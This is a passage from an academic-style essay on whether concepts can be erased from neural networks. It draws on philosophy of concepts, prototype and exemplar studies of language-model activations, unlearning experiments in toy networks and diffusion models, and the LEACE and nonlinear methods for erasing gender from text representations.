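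The philosopher Morris Weitz made this point about art in *The Role of Theory in Aesthetics* (1956), which calls a concept open if some imaginable case would require a decision about whether to extend it. Critics could not check *Finnegans Wake* against a list of properties to settle whether it was a novel. It resembled accepted novels in some ways and differed from them in others, so they had to decide whether the resemblances were enough. Critics did extend "painting" to cover collage, but they might decline to extend "sculpture" to another new work and call it a mobile instead.

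"Weapon" seems to be open in this sense. A list of weapons from 1990 would probably not have included hobby drones, but people have since used them to drop grenades. Someone erasing weapons from an image model has to decide whether to erase all hobby drones or only those carrying grenades.

Weitz drew a stronger conclusion, that a definition of art is logically impossible, but his critics have the better argument. Longworth and Scarantino point out that concepts such as knowledge and causation are just as hard to define, although novelty has little to do with them. They add that if all art did seek novelty, a definition could include seeking novelty as a condition. Another reply is that decisions about new cases can follow a principle, but the list of combinations doesn't contain one unless someone adds it.

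Everything resembles everything else in some respect, so "extend the list to anything sufficiently similar" doesn't work as a principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the resulting dilemma for theories of art. If a theory doesn't specify which respects matter, it counts far too many things as art, and if it does, it has become a definition. A removal method avoids this dilemma in practice only because its algorithm and the network's activations already determine which things count as similar, by a principle the developer may not have chosen.

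Weitz allows that people can close a concept for a purpose. "Tragedy" is open, but "extant Greek tragedy" is closed because the set of plays is fixed. The unlearning definition closes its target in the same way. A training set is finite, so "every example of a weapon in this training set" refers to a definite group of examples once someone has decided whether borderline cases such as kitchen knives count. Unlearning therefore requires a decision about each training example, but not defining attributes. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that there is no natural way to divide the examples for some capabilities, such as edge detection, which a network could learn from almost any picture.

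Even a complete set of decisions covers only the training data. Suppose a developer retrains a picture model without any examples of weapons, but keeps the images of hobby drones and quarry explosions. The model may still be able to draw a drone blowing up a car. Under the definition of Triantafillou and colleagues, this model is the standard for perfect unlearning even if it can draw that picture.

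## How language models group everyday things

The four tests can disagree, so it would help to know which account best fits the concepts in real networks. Everyday categories such as animals, tools and clothing are a good place to start because psychologists have collected human judgements about them for half a century.

### Averages against stored examples

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested the prototype and exemplar accounts on the same activations. They showed Llama 3 70B a list of definitions, each followed by an arrow and the word it defines. The list ended with a new definition followed only by an arrow. Given 24 worked examples, the model supplied the right word for 89% of the everyday objects in the test set. Xu and colleagues took the activation at the last arrow, in the second-to-last layer,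 as the model's representation of the object.

They then sorted 962 objects into 23 categories that people had labelled. The prototype version sets one object aside, averages the activations of the other members of each category, and assigns the object to the category with the nearest average. The exemplar version compares the object with every other object individually. If $d(x,e)$ is the distance between the object $x$ and a stored object $e$, the support for a category $K$ is

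$$\text{Support}(K)=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{e\in K}e^{-\beta\, d(x,e)}$$

and the object goes to the category with the most support. This is Nosofsky's measure of similarity, averaged over the category. The constant $\beta$ sets how steeply similarity falls with distance.

| Rule | Correct, newer category labels | Correct, older category labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest average (prototype) | 90.9% | 92.4% |
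| Similarity to stored objects (exemplar) | 87.5% | 88.6% |

Older word vectors did worse under the prototype rule. On the newer labels, FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, reached 77.9%, and vectors that separate a word's senses reached 85.1%.

The prototype rule leads the exemplar rule by about 33 of 962 objects on the newer labels. It leads even though Xu and colleagues chose the value of $\beta$ that gave the exemplar rule its best score, an advantage the prototype rule didn't have. But averaging may have hurt the exemplar rule. At the chosen value, 100, a stored object that is 0.05 further away counts for less than 1% as much. A few near neighbours then supply almost all of a category's support, and dividing by the size of the category penalises large categories for their distant members. In the five-feature example, the choice between averages and totals decided whether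 a deleted item stayed in the category, so it could plausibly matter here too.

The experiment is also a limited test of the exemplar account. The stored "examples" it used are kinds of things, such as cheetahs in general, and the activation for "cheetah" already summarizes a great deal of text. Xu and colleagues did not compare the objects with individual passages from the training data. They also left out objects that belonged to more than one category, which are the ones most like the kitchen knife.

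Even if the prototype rule scored perfectly, that would show only that the activations are arranged so that comparing them with each category's average gives the right answer. Similarly, a surveyor could assign most houses in a county to the right village by measuring the distance to each village's midpoint, even though nobody used the midpoints when building the houses. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models do not necessarily use these representations when generating ordinary text.

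### Robins, penguins and the word "bird"

A model that represents categories as prototypes should also treat some members as better examples than others. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in more than 40 models, using 1,049 items in 34 categories and human ratings collected in the 1970s, which came from Rosch and the study *Natural categories*.

Shani and colleagues first checked whether the models' vectors fall into human categories without any labels. They used an algorithm called k-means to divide the items into as many groups as people have categories, keeping each group as compact as possible. They scored the match with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect one. The score at each model's best layer was typically about 0.55. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, as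 good as or better than models a hundred times its size. So the models recover the broad human groupings but put many items in the wrong group.

The models matched human judgments of typicality much less closely. Shani and colleagues compared people's ratings with the closeness of each item's vector to the vector for its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird". The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and reached 0.38 for BERT, far below the correlations for Rosch and Mervis's family-resemblance scores.

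Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of categories but miss their internal structure. That seems too strong, because the vector for the word "bird" may be a poor summary of birds. People use "furniture" and "chair" in different kinds of sentence, which could push the two vectors apart even if chairs are typical furniture. It would be fairer to measure each member's distance from the average of the members than from the category's name. The choice of layer also matters, because the layers that best separated the categories tracked typicality worse than the input layer did.

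They also measured how each grouping trades compression against detail:

$$\mathcal{L}=\Big[\log_2|X|-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}|c|\log_2|c|\Big]+\beta\cdot\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2$$

Here $|X|$ is the number of items, $|c|$ the size of a group, $e_i$ an item's vector and $\bar e_c$ the group's average vector. The bracketed term is the number of bits that an item's group provides about which item it is. For eight items, it is 3 bits if each has its own group, 1 bit if there are two groups of four, and 0 if they are all in one group. The other term is the average squared distance between an item's vector and its group's average, so it measures the detail lost by treating the group's members as alike. Merging groups lowers the bracketed term and raises the other, and a lower total means a more efficient grouping.

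With $\beta$ set to 1, the models' groups scored lower than human categories at every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues infer that models favour compression while people keep nuance. But k-means chooses its groups to make that squared distance small, so the comparison is biased towards the models' groups.

### Kinds of dog

Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, studied more specific categories by asking 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and fir trees. They gave eight open models the same task. The models' most readily produced answers matched people's at most 25% of the time. For dogs, one model's top five and people's both included the German shepherd, labrador and golden retriever, but the model's other two were the beagle and husky, while people's were the dachshund and chihuahua.

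Some of the models' answers name things that don't seem to exist. Llama 3.1 70B apparently extended the pattern of the five-armed candelabrum to thirteen arms, which looks more like applying a rule than recalling an example.

Pedrotti and colleagues then gave each model up to ten of the people's answers and checked which category name made the sentence most likely according to the model. The models picked the right one of the 187 specific categories 84% to 98% of the time, but the right broad category only 38% to 64% of the time, even though there were only 12 to choose from. This fits Rosch and Mervis's finding that cars have more in common with each other than vehicles do. Wording probably explains part of the gap, though, since the Italian for "Christmas fir" contains the word for "fir".

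In a final task, the models had to distinguish the answer people gave most readily from the one they gave least readily. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 59% of the time when the two were close and 70% when they were far apart, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predictions reflect some of the human ordering, although common phrases are easier to predict than rare ones whether or not they name typical members. All eight models are small by current standards, so their error rates are weak evidence about newer models.

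### Categories as shapes

None of this shows whether the members of a category share anything inside the network. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, approached that question through the last step of a language model, in which every token $y$ has a vector $\gamma(y)$. If $\lambda$ is the final activation, then

$$P(y)\propto e^{\lambda\cdot\gamma(y)}$$

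Directions for two-way contrasts are easy to find in a language model. For example, subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen" gives a direction from male to female. A direction for "animal" is harder to find because the concept has no natural opposite to subtract.

Park and colleagues therefore start from what a direction for "animal" should do. Moving an activation along it should make animal words more likely, without changing which animal is likely. Suppose someone adds $\alpha v$ to the activation. The odds of "dog" against "cat" are then multiplied by

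$$e^{\alpha\, v\cdot(\gamma(\text{dog})-\gamma(\text{cat}))}$$

These odds stay the same only if $v\cdot\gamma(\text{dog})=v\cdot\gamma(\text{cat})$. The same holds for any other pair of animals, so every animal must have the same score along $v$, whether it is a robin or a penguin. A network that met this condition would have something very like a defining attribute for animals, even if no such attribute exists outside the network. The condition also makes $v$ orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "dog" and "cat", which is why Park and colleagues say that hierarchy appears as orthogonality.

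These vectors have a length as well as a direction, so each one is also a point. The points for mammal, bird, fish and reptile are the corners of a tetrahedron, which represents the category they make up. In general, a category is a polytope (a flat-sided solid in any number of dimensions) whose corners are its members' vectors. Park and colleagues tested their predictions on Gemma and Llama 3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy.

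But Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, obtained similar results from random data. Two random vectors in a 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine of around 0.04, so they are almost at right angles anyway, and almost any four points are the corners of a tetrahedron.

Park replied that the right angles in the random data came from overlapping word lists. A simple case shows how this can happen. Give $N$ animal words random vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Let $M$ be their average and $m$ the average of the dogs among them. Then $M\cdot m$ and $M\cdot M$ both equal $1/N$, so

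$$M\cdot(m-M)=0$$

The vector for "animal" is at right angles to the step from "animal" to "dog", even though the vectors carry no meaning. If $m$ comes from dogs that are not in $M$'s list, the result is $-1/N$ rather than zero. When Park separated the lists in a similar way, the right angles disappeared from the shuffled data but remained in the real vectors, which is a good answer to the objection about hierarchy. On polytopes, Park says the contribution was to give the vectors a length. The shapes follow from that, so they are weak evidence about how a model organises a category.

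The right angles may not be exact either. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a hierarchy from how often words appear near one another. Broad branches of WordNet separate along the directions in which the words vary most, and finer branches separate along directions with less variation. Words can end up close together because their contexts overlap, even if no single context is common to all of them. This is closer to family resemblance than to a definition. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) also points out that the original method handles only concepts that fit in a single token, so it cannot place Babe Ruth among the baseball players.

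*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision model DINO, combines shapes with prototypes. It follows the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors in treating a concept as a convex region, so anything on a straight line between two members is also a member. The prototypes are often at the extremes of the region, whereas Xu and colleagues' averages lie in the middle.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

Days of the week are a good test of whether the points between a group's members mean anything. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the seven days in order around a circle. They count a feature as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. On a circle, a point's horizontal position restricts its vertical one,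 whereas latitude and longitude could be independent. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that these models use the circle to calculate with days.

A concept arranged in a circle is hard to erase by removing one direction. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at the far right, deleting the horizontal direction leaves them at heights of 0, 0.78, 0.97, 0.43, −0.43, −0.97 and −0.78, so all seven are still distinct. The average of the days is also a poor prototype, because it is at the centre of the circle, where there is no day.

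Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the arcs between the days of the week mean anything. They moved an early activation of Llama 3.1 8B around the circle in equal steps. The model's later activations and output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted. In tens of thousands of excerpts from the web, the activations clustered at the days and left the arcs empty. So even when a category's members lie on a smooth shape, the model may not treat the points between them as further members.

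Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, tested larger categories by inserting points into a model and reading what it wrote. They estimated a region for each of six concepts, including animals, plants and vehicles, drew random points from it, and blended each point $s$ into the current activation $h$:

$$h'=(1-\alpha)h+\alpha s$$

A good region should make the model write fluently about many different animals, and only animals, while still answering the prompt. On a combined scale from 0 to 2, the better of two single-direction methods scored 1.04 on Gemma 3 1B. Methods that allowed several directions around the category's average scored between 1.54 and 1.59. Points scattered around the average in every direction, with no other structure, scored 1.39.

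Appapogu and colleagues think this may indirectly support the view that concepts are prototypes. It is better evidence than a sorting task provides, because the average changes what the model does. But it shows that a point near the average is enough to evoke animals, which could be true even if the model never computes the average. In the three other models, scattering points around the average worked much less well, so the directions mattered more in those models.

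Appapogu and colleagues fitted the regions with some animals left out, sometimes a whole group such as the reptiles. With the best methods, Gemma 3 1B's answers contained about 72 instances of animals that were not in the fitting data. This may be the most useful result for erasure, because an incomplete list of members can be enough to find a region that also evokes unlisted ones. But removing the region might still leave the model able to produce those animals in some other way.

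## Exactly specified concepts in small networks

If concepts are hard to erase because nobody can define them, concepts with exact definitions should be easier to erase. Researchers can test this in small networks. They write a definition as a logical formula, train a network to apply it, and work out from the weights how it does so.

### A formula in the weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained a network on lists of sixteen variables, each either on or off. The network had to answer yes if both members of at least one of eight pairs were on:

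$$(x_3\land x_{11})\lor(x_9\land x_{13})\lor(x_2\land x_6)\lor\dots$$

Each bracket is called a clause, and each clause is a classical concept. The whole formula has the form that Longworth and Scarantino proposed for art.

A neuron is the unit that computes one of the numbers in an activation. In this network, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. One neuron is enough to detect a pair:

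$$\max(0,\;x_3+x_{11}-1)$$

The result is 1 if both variables are on and 0 otherwise. The network's first layer had sixteen neurons, enough to give each of the eight pairs its own. But after training, the pair $x_3$ and $x_{11}$ used six neurons, and one of those six also responded to three other pairs. Two neurons responded when $x_3$ and $x_4$ were on, even though these are not one of the eight pairs. Other neurons cancelled false alarms like this by pushing the answer towards no. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping arrangements because there are many more of them than non-overlapping ones.

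They could still recover the formula from the first layer's weights alone. They paired each variable with the one whose weights were most similar, ignoring signs. This nearly always gave the right pairs if the network had enough training data to learn the formula well. So each clause has an exact definition and a researcher can find it in the network, but it shares its neurons with other clauses.

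### Unlearning a clause

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove one or two clauses at a time from networks of this kind. Their formulas had four to eight clauses, each with four to eight variables.

Kodama and colleagues used three methods. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to increase the network's error on examples of the target. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the target, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the original on examples that leave out the target. For each method, they chose settings that stopped the network from detecting the target while keeping its detection of the other clauses as good as possible.

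An edited network answered as if it had lost the clause, but gradient ascent and task vectors had barely changed the weights. The cosine distance between the old and new weights, which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles, was at most 0.02 for these two methods and about 1 for distillation.

Kodama and colleagues then retrained the edited networks for up to 60 steps and recorded how many steps each took to detect 80% of the target's examples again. The table gives the median for formulas whose clauses share no variables.

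| Method | Retrained on the target | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on the other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs never recovered) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 17 | never | never |

The first column is weak evidence that anything survived, since a network can learn a simple clause from scratch given enough examples. The last column is much stronger evidence because those networks were given no examples of the target clause. The clause still came back in about half of the runs after gradient ascent and in most runs after task vectors. When clauses shared variables, it came back in 83% of runs after gradient ascent and in all of them after task vectors. Gradient ascent and task vectors had therefore mostly masked the clause.

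The recovery times count only correct detections, so a network that had become more likely to answer yes to everything would also seem to have recovered. Such a bias is probably not the whole explanation, because the distilled networks had the same retraining on other clauses and almost never recovered.

For each neuron and clause, Kodama and colleagues also compared the change in the weights during recovery with the change during erasure. They found that the two changes lay almost along the same line and concluded that retraining tends to restore the original encoding. I would rely less on this measurement than on the recovery itself, because it doesn't distinguish weights moving back toward their original values from weights moving further away. The variables in a clause also play identical roles, so training will tend to shift their weights by similar amounts. Both changes could therefore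 lie along one line even if retraining restored none of the original encoding.

None of the three methods used the definition. An engineer who had read the formula from the weights could set every weight leading from the target's variables to zero. Where clauses share no variables, this should remove the target and leave the others intact. A definition can therefore help someone who also knows how the network encodes it, but its existence was not enough to make these methods work.

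Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a similar pattern in small language models. In one experiment, they tried to remove multiplication and division, which are precisely defined, while keeping addition and subtraction. They trained a comparison model that had never seen multiplication or division, then fine-tuned the original model until its output probabilities almost exactly matched the comparison model's. When they trained both models on multiplication and division, the fine-tuned model learned much faster. A new model trained from random weights to match the same outputs learned about as slowly as the comparison model.

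This matters for the definition of unlearning because Triantafillou and colleagues left open how to measure whether two models are indistinguishable. If the measure is the models' outputs, Lee and colleagues' fine-tuned model counts as indistinguishable from the comparison model, although it plainly retained something the comparison model never had. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) similarly argues that the last stage of a model can become insensitive to a concept that the earlier layers still encode.

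Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise between fine-tuning a model and starting again. They mixed random noise $N$ into the weights $\theta$ of a model that had been through unlearning, then repaired the damage by training it to imitate its undamaged self:

$$\theta'=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N$$

The constant $\beta$ scales the noise, and a larger $\alpha$ means more damage, which made relearning slower but meant the repair took more compute. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 already helped noticeably when the target was the Korean language, whereas arithmetic needed at least 0.55. The two experiments differ too much to compare strictly, but this result is the opposite of what one would expect if definitions made concepts easy to remove.

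### Giving red a place of its own

Another approach is to decide where a network will represent a concept before the network learns it. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) applies this approach to the colour red in an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from that list. Here the inputs were colours, given as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1. The list had four or five numbers, rescaled to form a vector of length 1.

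During training, a small random sample of colours received the label "red". The probability of a label was

$$p=0.08\left[r\left(1-\tfrac{g}{2}-\tfrac{b}{2}\right)\right]^8$$

Pure red therefore gets the label 8% of the time, and an orange with half the maximum green gets it about 0.8% of the time. The formula is exact, but it is closer to a prototype, with pure red as the summary, than to a classical definition, because it sets no boundary between red and everything else. On average, only 83 of about 96,000 training samples had the label.

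Whenever a labelled colour came up, an extra penalty pulled its activation $\hat z$ towards a fixed direction $v$, the first dimension of the list:

$$1-\hat z\cdot v$$

In the five-dimensional version, further penalties pushed all colours away from that dimension. These penalties were strong early in training, to clear the space, and the pull on red dominated later.

Fraser and Wielopolski then removed red in two ways. Suppression leaves the weights unchanged and subtracts the red component from each activation as it passes through the network, so anyone who controls the network can switch the suppression off. Deletion permanently zeroes all the weights into and out of red's dimension.

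The difference is clearest for cyan, the opposite of red. In the four-dimensional version, which had no penalties to keep other colours away, suppression damaged red but not cyan. Deletion raised the error by 0.33 for red and 0.34 for cyan, probably because the network had put cyan at the other end of red's dimension. Suppression acts only on activations that point towards red, but deletion removes both ends. In the five-dimensional version, deletion raised the error for red by 0.34 without harming cyan, lime, purple or the greys. The network reconstructed red about as badly as if it had picked a colour at random, which would give an average error of one third.

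Those figures come from the best of the 60 networks that Fraser and Wielopolski trained for each experiment. They measured selectivity with R², the share of the variation in error explained by a colour's similarity to red. Across the runs, suppression in four dimensions scored 0.95 ± 0.02, and deletion in five dimensions scored 0.86 ± 0.15. Deletion was thus much less reliable, and its result depended heavily on the random starting weights. Even with a high score, colours other than red can be damaged, but the damage fades predictably as they become less red. That may be the best achievable result for a concept with no clear boundary.

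The same approach worked for a concept that needs two dimensions. Fraser and Wielopolski confined vivid colours to a plane, where they formed a colour wheel, and deleted both of its dimensions. The network could no longer reconstruct hues, but it could still reconstruct black, grey and white. The whole circle could be removed because training had put it in a known place. Removing only one direction from the circle of weekdays, by contrast, would leave all seven days distinct.

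Red had the same formula in both versions of the network, but it could be deleted cleanly only from the version where training had reserved a dimension for it. The versions also differed in size, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it suggests that the concept's place in the network mattered more than how it was specified. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) provides some indirect support from image classifiers. Some networks begin to generalise well only long after they have fitted their training data, which researchers call grokking. After grokking, the weight changes that would remove the unwanted examples overlapped less with those that affected the remaining examples, and removal did less damage.

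It is less certain that deletion is permanent. Fraser and Wielopolski did not report trying to teach the networks red again, the test that exposed the weakness of gradient ascent. They also point out that red inputs could produce unusually small activations before the rescaling step, which would let an attacker detect that something had been removed. Colours are also an easy case because their similarities are unambiguous. A follow-up project, z0u's *SCA2*, is extending the method to small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Sycophancy is the leading candidate for a later test on a real safety problem.

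### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Full-size image generators show a similar split between hiding a concept and removing it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects, such as churches, chainsaws and golf balls, and three artists' styles. They distinguish guidance-based avoidance, which steers the model away from a concept when a user prompts for it, from destruction-based removal, which makes the model unlikely to draw the concept at all.

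With ordinary prompts, all seven methods looked successful, because a classifier recognised the erased object in fewer than 5% of the pictures. Lu and colleagues then used four kinds of probe, which here means any test for leftover knowledge.

One kind searches for an input that brings the concept back, for instance by optimising the activation for an invented word until it produces pictures of a church. Another provides visual context, such as a picture with its centre blanked out, or one started by the original model for the edited model to finish. A third adds extra noise at every denoising step so that the model reaches pictures it would normally miss. The last tracks what the model generates in place of the concept as the erasure gets stronger.

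Methods that mainly change how the model responds to the prompt did badly. After an edit to only the cross-attention layers, the object returned in 71% of pictures when Lu and colleagues optimised an invented word. After gradient ascent, it returned in under 1%. But gradient ascent also did far more harm to unrelated objects, which the classifier recognised in only 52% of pictures, against 75% after the cross-attention edit. Gradient ascent may appear more thorough partly because the model draws everything worse, though that can't fully explain a figure as low as 1%.

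Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to replace the erased concept with one consistent alternative, while two avoidance methods produced more varied images. Lu and colleagues propose that a destructive method leaves the guidance working, so the model is still steered toward the concept and produces the closest image it can.

Some methods do not fit neatly on either side of the split. The task-vector method resisted the search for inputs, but its model could still fill in the missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Another method, STEREO, blocked almost every adversarial prompt, but the erased object reappeared in about a fifth of pictures when the original model did the first ten of fifty denoising steps. Lu and colleagues also leave open how far a removal should reach, for example whether erasing Van Gogh's style should affect Edvard Munch's.

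Gradient ascent was one of the most destructive methods in Stable Diffusion, but in the two-layer networks it barely changed the weights and the clause soon returned. This may be partly because Kodama and colleagues tuned it to spare the other clauses, whereas in Stable Diffusion it damaged much besides the target concept. The tests also differed, since Lu and colleagues varied the inputs and the sampling process but never retrained the edited models. A concept that none of their probes could recover might therefore still return after a little fine-tuning.

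## Gender in text representations

Outside toy networks, developers rarely have a formula for the concept they want to remove. The closest substitute is a label on every example. Gender is a common test case, and researchers often study it using a dataset of about 400,000 short web biographies, each labeled with the person's gender (male or female) and profession (one of 28).

A typical aim is to screen job applicants without letting gender affect the result. A language model turns each biography into an activation, an erasure method edits the activation, and a separate classifier predicts the profession from the edited version. The language model can still detect gender because its weights don't change, but the classifier should not be able to detect it from the edited activations.

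### Deleting one direction at a time

Iterative nullspace projection, a method from 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict gender and deletes the direction the classifier uses. It then trains a new classifier on what is left, deletes its direction too, and repeats until the classifiers do no better than guessing.

This can take many rounds because the direction that best separates women from men is generally not the line joining their averages. Deleting that direction can leave the averages apart, and the next classifier can use the remaining difference. Each deletion also removes anything else that varied along that direction. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) ran 20 rounds to remove part of speech, a label with 18 values, from BERT's activations. This deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, while their own method, LEACE, deleted 17. After the 20 rounds, a classifier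 could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

### Equal averages

LEACE aims for linear guardedness, where no linear classifier beats a constant guess. If $x$ is an activation, $z$ its label and $L$ a measure of error, the exact condition is

$$\min_{w,b}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(w\cdot x+b,\;z)\big]=\min_{b}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(b,\;z)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The equation must hold for every convex loss $L$, meaning any loss for which the error of an average prediction is never greater than the average error of the predictions. The usual training losses for linear classifiers are convex.

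Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness holds exactly when the groups have the same average activation. Suppose first that women and men share an average activation, $m$, and take any linear predictor $w\cdot x+b$. Its average prediction is $w\cdot m+b$ for both groups. Because the loss $L$ is convex, the predictor's average loss within each group is at least the loss of that average prediction. A constant predictor that always outputs $w\cdot m+b$ therefore does at least as well.

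Now suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant one, and let $L$ be the loss that researchers normally use to train probes. If $z$ is 1 for women and 0 for men, the best constant predictor gives everyone the probability $p$, the share of women in the data. The gradient of the average error, as $w$ moves away from zero, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-z)\,x\big]=p\,(\bar x-\bar x_{\text{women}})$$

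If this were not zero, a small change in $w$ would reduce the error. So the women's average must equal the overall average, and therefore must also equal the men's average.

An eraser then only has to bring the averages together, ideally with as small an edit as possible. LEACE first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, deletes the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and undoes the rescaling. With two groups, its formula reduces to

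$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\bar x)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the two averages, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activation's numbers vary together. The fraction is a single number, so every activation moves along $\delta$. This is why erasing a two-valued label removes at most one dimension, and why erasing 18 parts of speech removes 17. Among all edits that multiply the activation by a fixed matrix and add a constant, this one achieves guardedness with the smallest average squared change.

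An example from Belrose and colleagues has four equally common kinds of activation, each consisting of two numbers. Let the first number be 1 for a long biography and −1 for a short one. The second number is the first plus 1 if the biography is of a woman, and the first minus 1 if it is of a man.

| Biography | Original | Second number deleted | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, woman | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
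| Long, man | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Short, woman | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Short, man | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The women's average is (0, 1) and the men's is (0, −1), so $\delta$ is (0, 2). The fraction in the formula is half the second number minus half the first, so LEACE replaces the second number with a copy of the first. Deleting the second number also removes gender, but the average squared change is 2, compared with 1 for LEACE, because LEACE keeps the part of the second number that was about length.

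On the real biographies, linear classifiers could do no better than guess gender after LEACE, while accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. For each profession, Belrose and colleagues also compared the shares of women and men whom the classifier identified correctly. The typical gap between these shares fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the profession classifier to the edited activations.

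LEACE can also work inside a running language model. An edit at one layer changes what later layers receive, so Belrose and colleagues fitted an edit at the first layer, passed the edited activations to the second, fitted a new edit there, and so on. When they removed part of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting the same number of random directions had no effect, so the model seems to use what LEACE removed.

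### What equal averages leave behind

In the table above, women and men end up at the same points, so no trace of gender remains, which is unusual. In the five-feature example, sums of squares still separated the two groups. In a simpler case, women are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average to (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, but the product of the two numbers is positive for every woman and negative for every man.

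A classifier built from linear scores can use this too if it chooses among more than two answers. Suppose the women at (1, 1) are surgeons and those at (−1, −1) are teachers, while the men at (1, −1) are pilots and those at (−1, 1) are cooks. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes a classifier that would score surgeons by $x_1+x_2$, teachers by $-x_1-x_2$, pilots by $x_1-x_2$ and cooks by $-x_1+x_2$. Although each score is linear, picking the highest is not a linear step. The predicted profession identifies the corner, which reveals the gender.

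Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that a classifier with only two answers cannot leak an erased two-valued label. The proof covers predictors that output one probability on each side of a cut-off and assumes that none of them can predict the label from the erased activations. Equal averages don't guarantee that this assumption holds, because a single cut-off can still pick out some members of one group, as in the five-feature example.

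In practice, small neural networks can still recover much of the information LEACE is meant to erase. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to four image models' activations for celebrity photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. They measured recovery by how often a classifier ranks a random photograph with the attribute above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the photographs used to fit LEACE and about 0.54 to 0.55 on new ones. Small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

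### The cost of removing the rest

To stop nonlinear classifiers as well, an eraser has to make the whole distribution of activations the same for both groups. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this by density matching. They define the similarity of two activations as

$$k(x,x')=e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

and take the average similarity between two women, plus the average between two men, minus twice the average between a woman and a man. With unlimited data, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The method keeps a chosen number of dimensions and searches for those that bring this quantity as close to zero as possible.

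LEACE compares each group's average, much as a prototype theory of concepts would, while density matching compares individual examples using a similarity that decreases with distance, as in Nosofsky's account.

Density matching removed gender from the biographies almost completely, but accuracy in predicting profession fell from 80.0% to 54.1%. Another common dataset contains tweets labeled for sentiment and "race". On these tweets, density matching reduced recovery of the race label from 88.0% to 57.2% (guessing would give 50%) and accuracy on sentiment from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two older nonlinear methods did better on the tweets, with 53.7% for race and 73.9% for sentiment.

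These recovery rates depend on the classifier used to recover the label. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that KRaM, one of the older methods, left gender in the biographies recoverable at only 3 points above chance. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tried several kinds of nonlinear classifier and reported the most successful. In their tests, even the best of the earlier methods, which included KRaM, left gender recoverable at 8 points above chance. The two teams' implementations may also differ, but a low recovery rate is clearly weaker evidence of erasure if only one kind of classifier has been tried.

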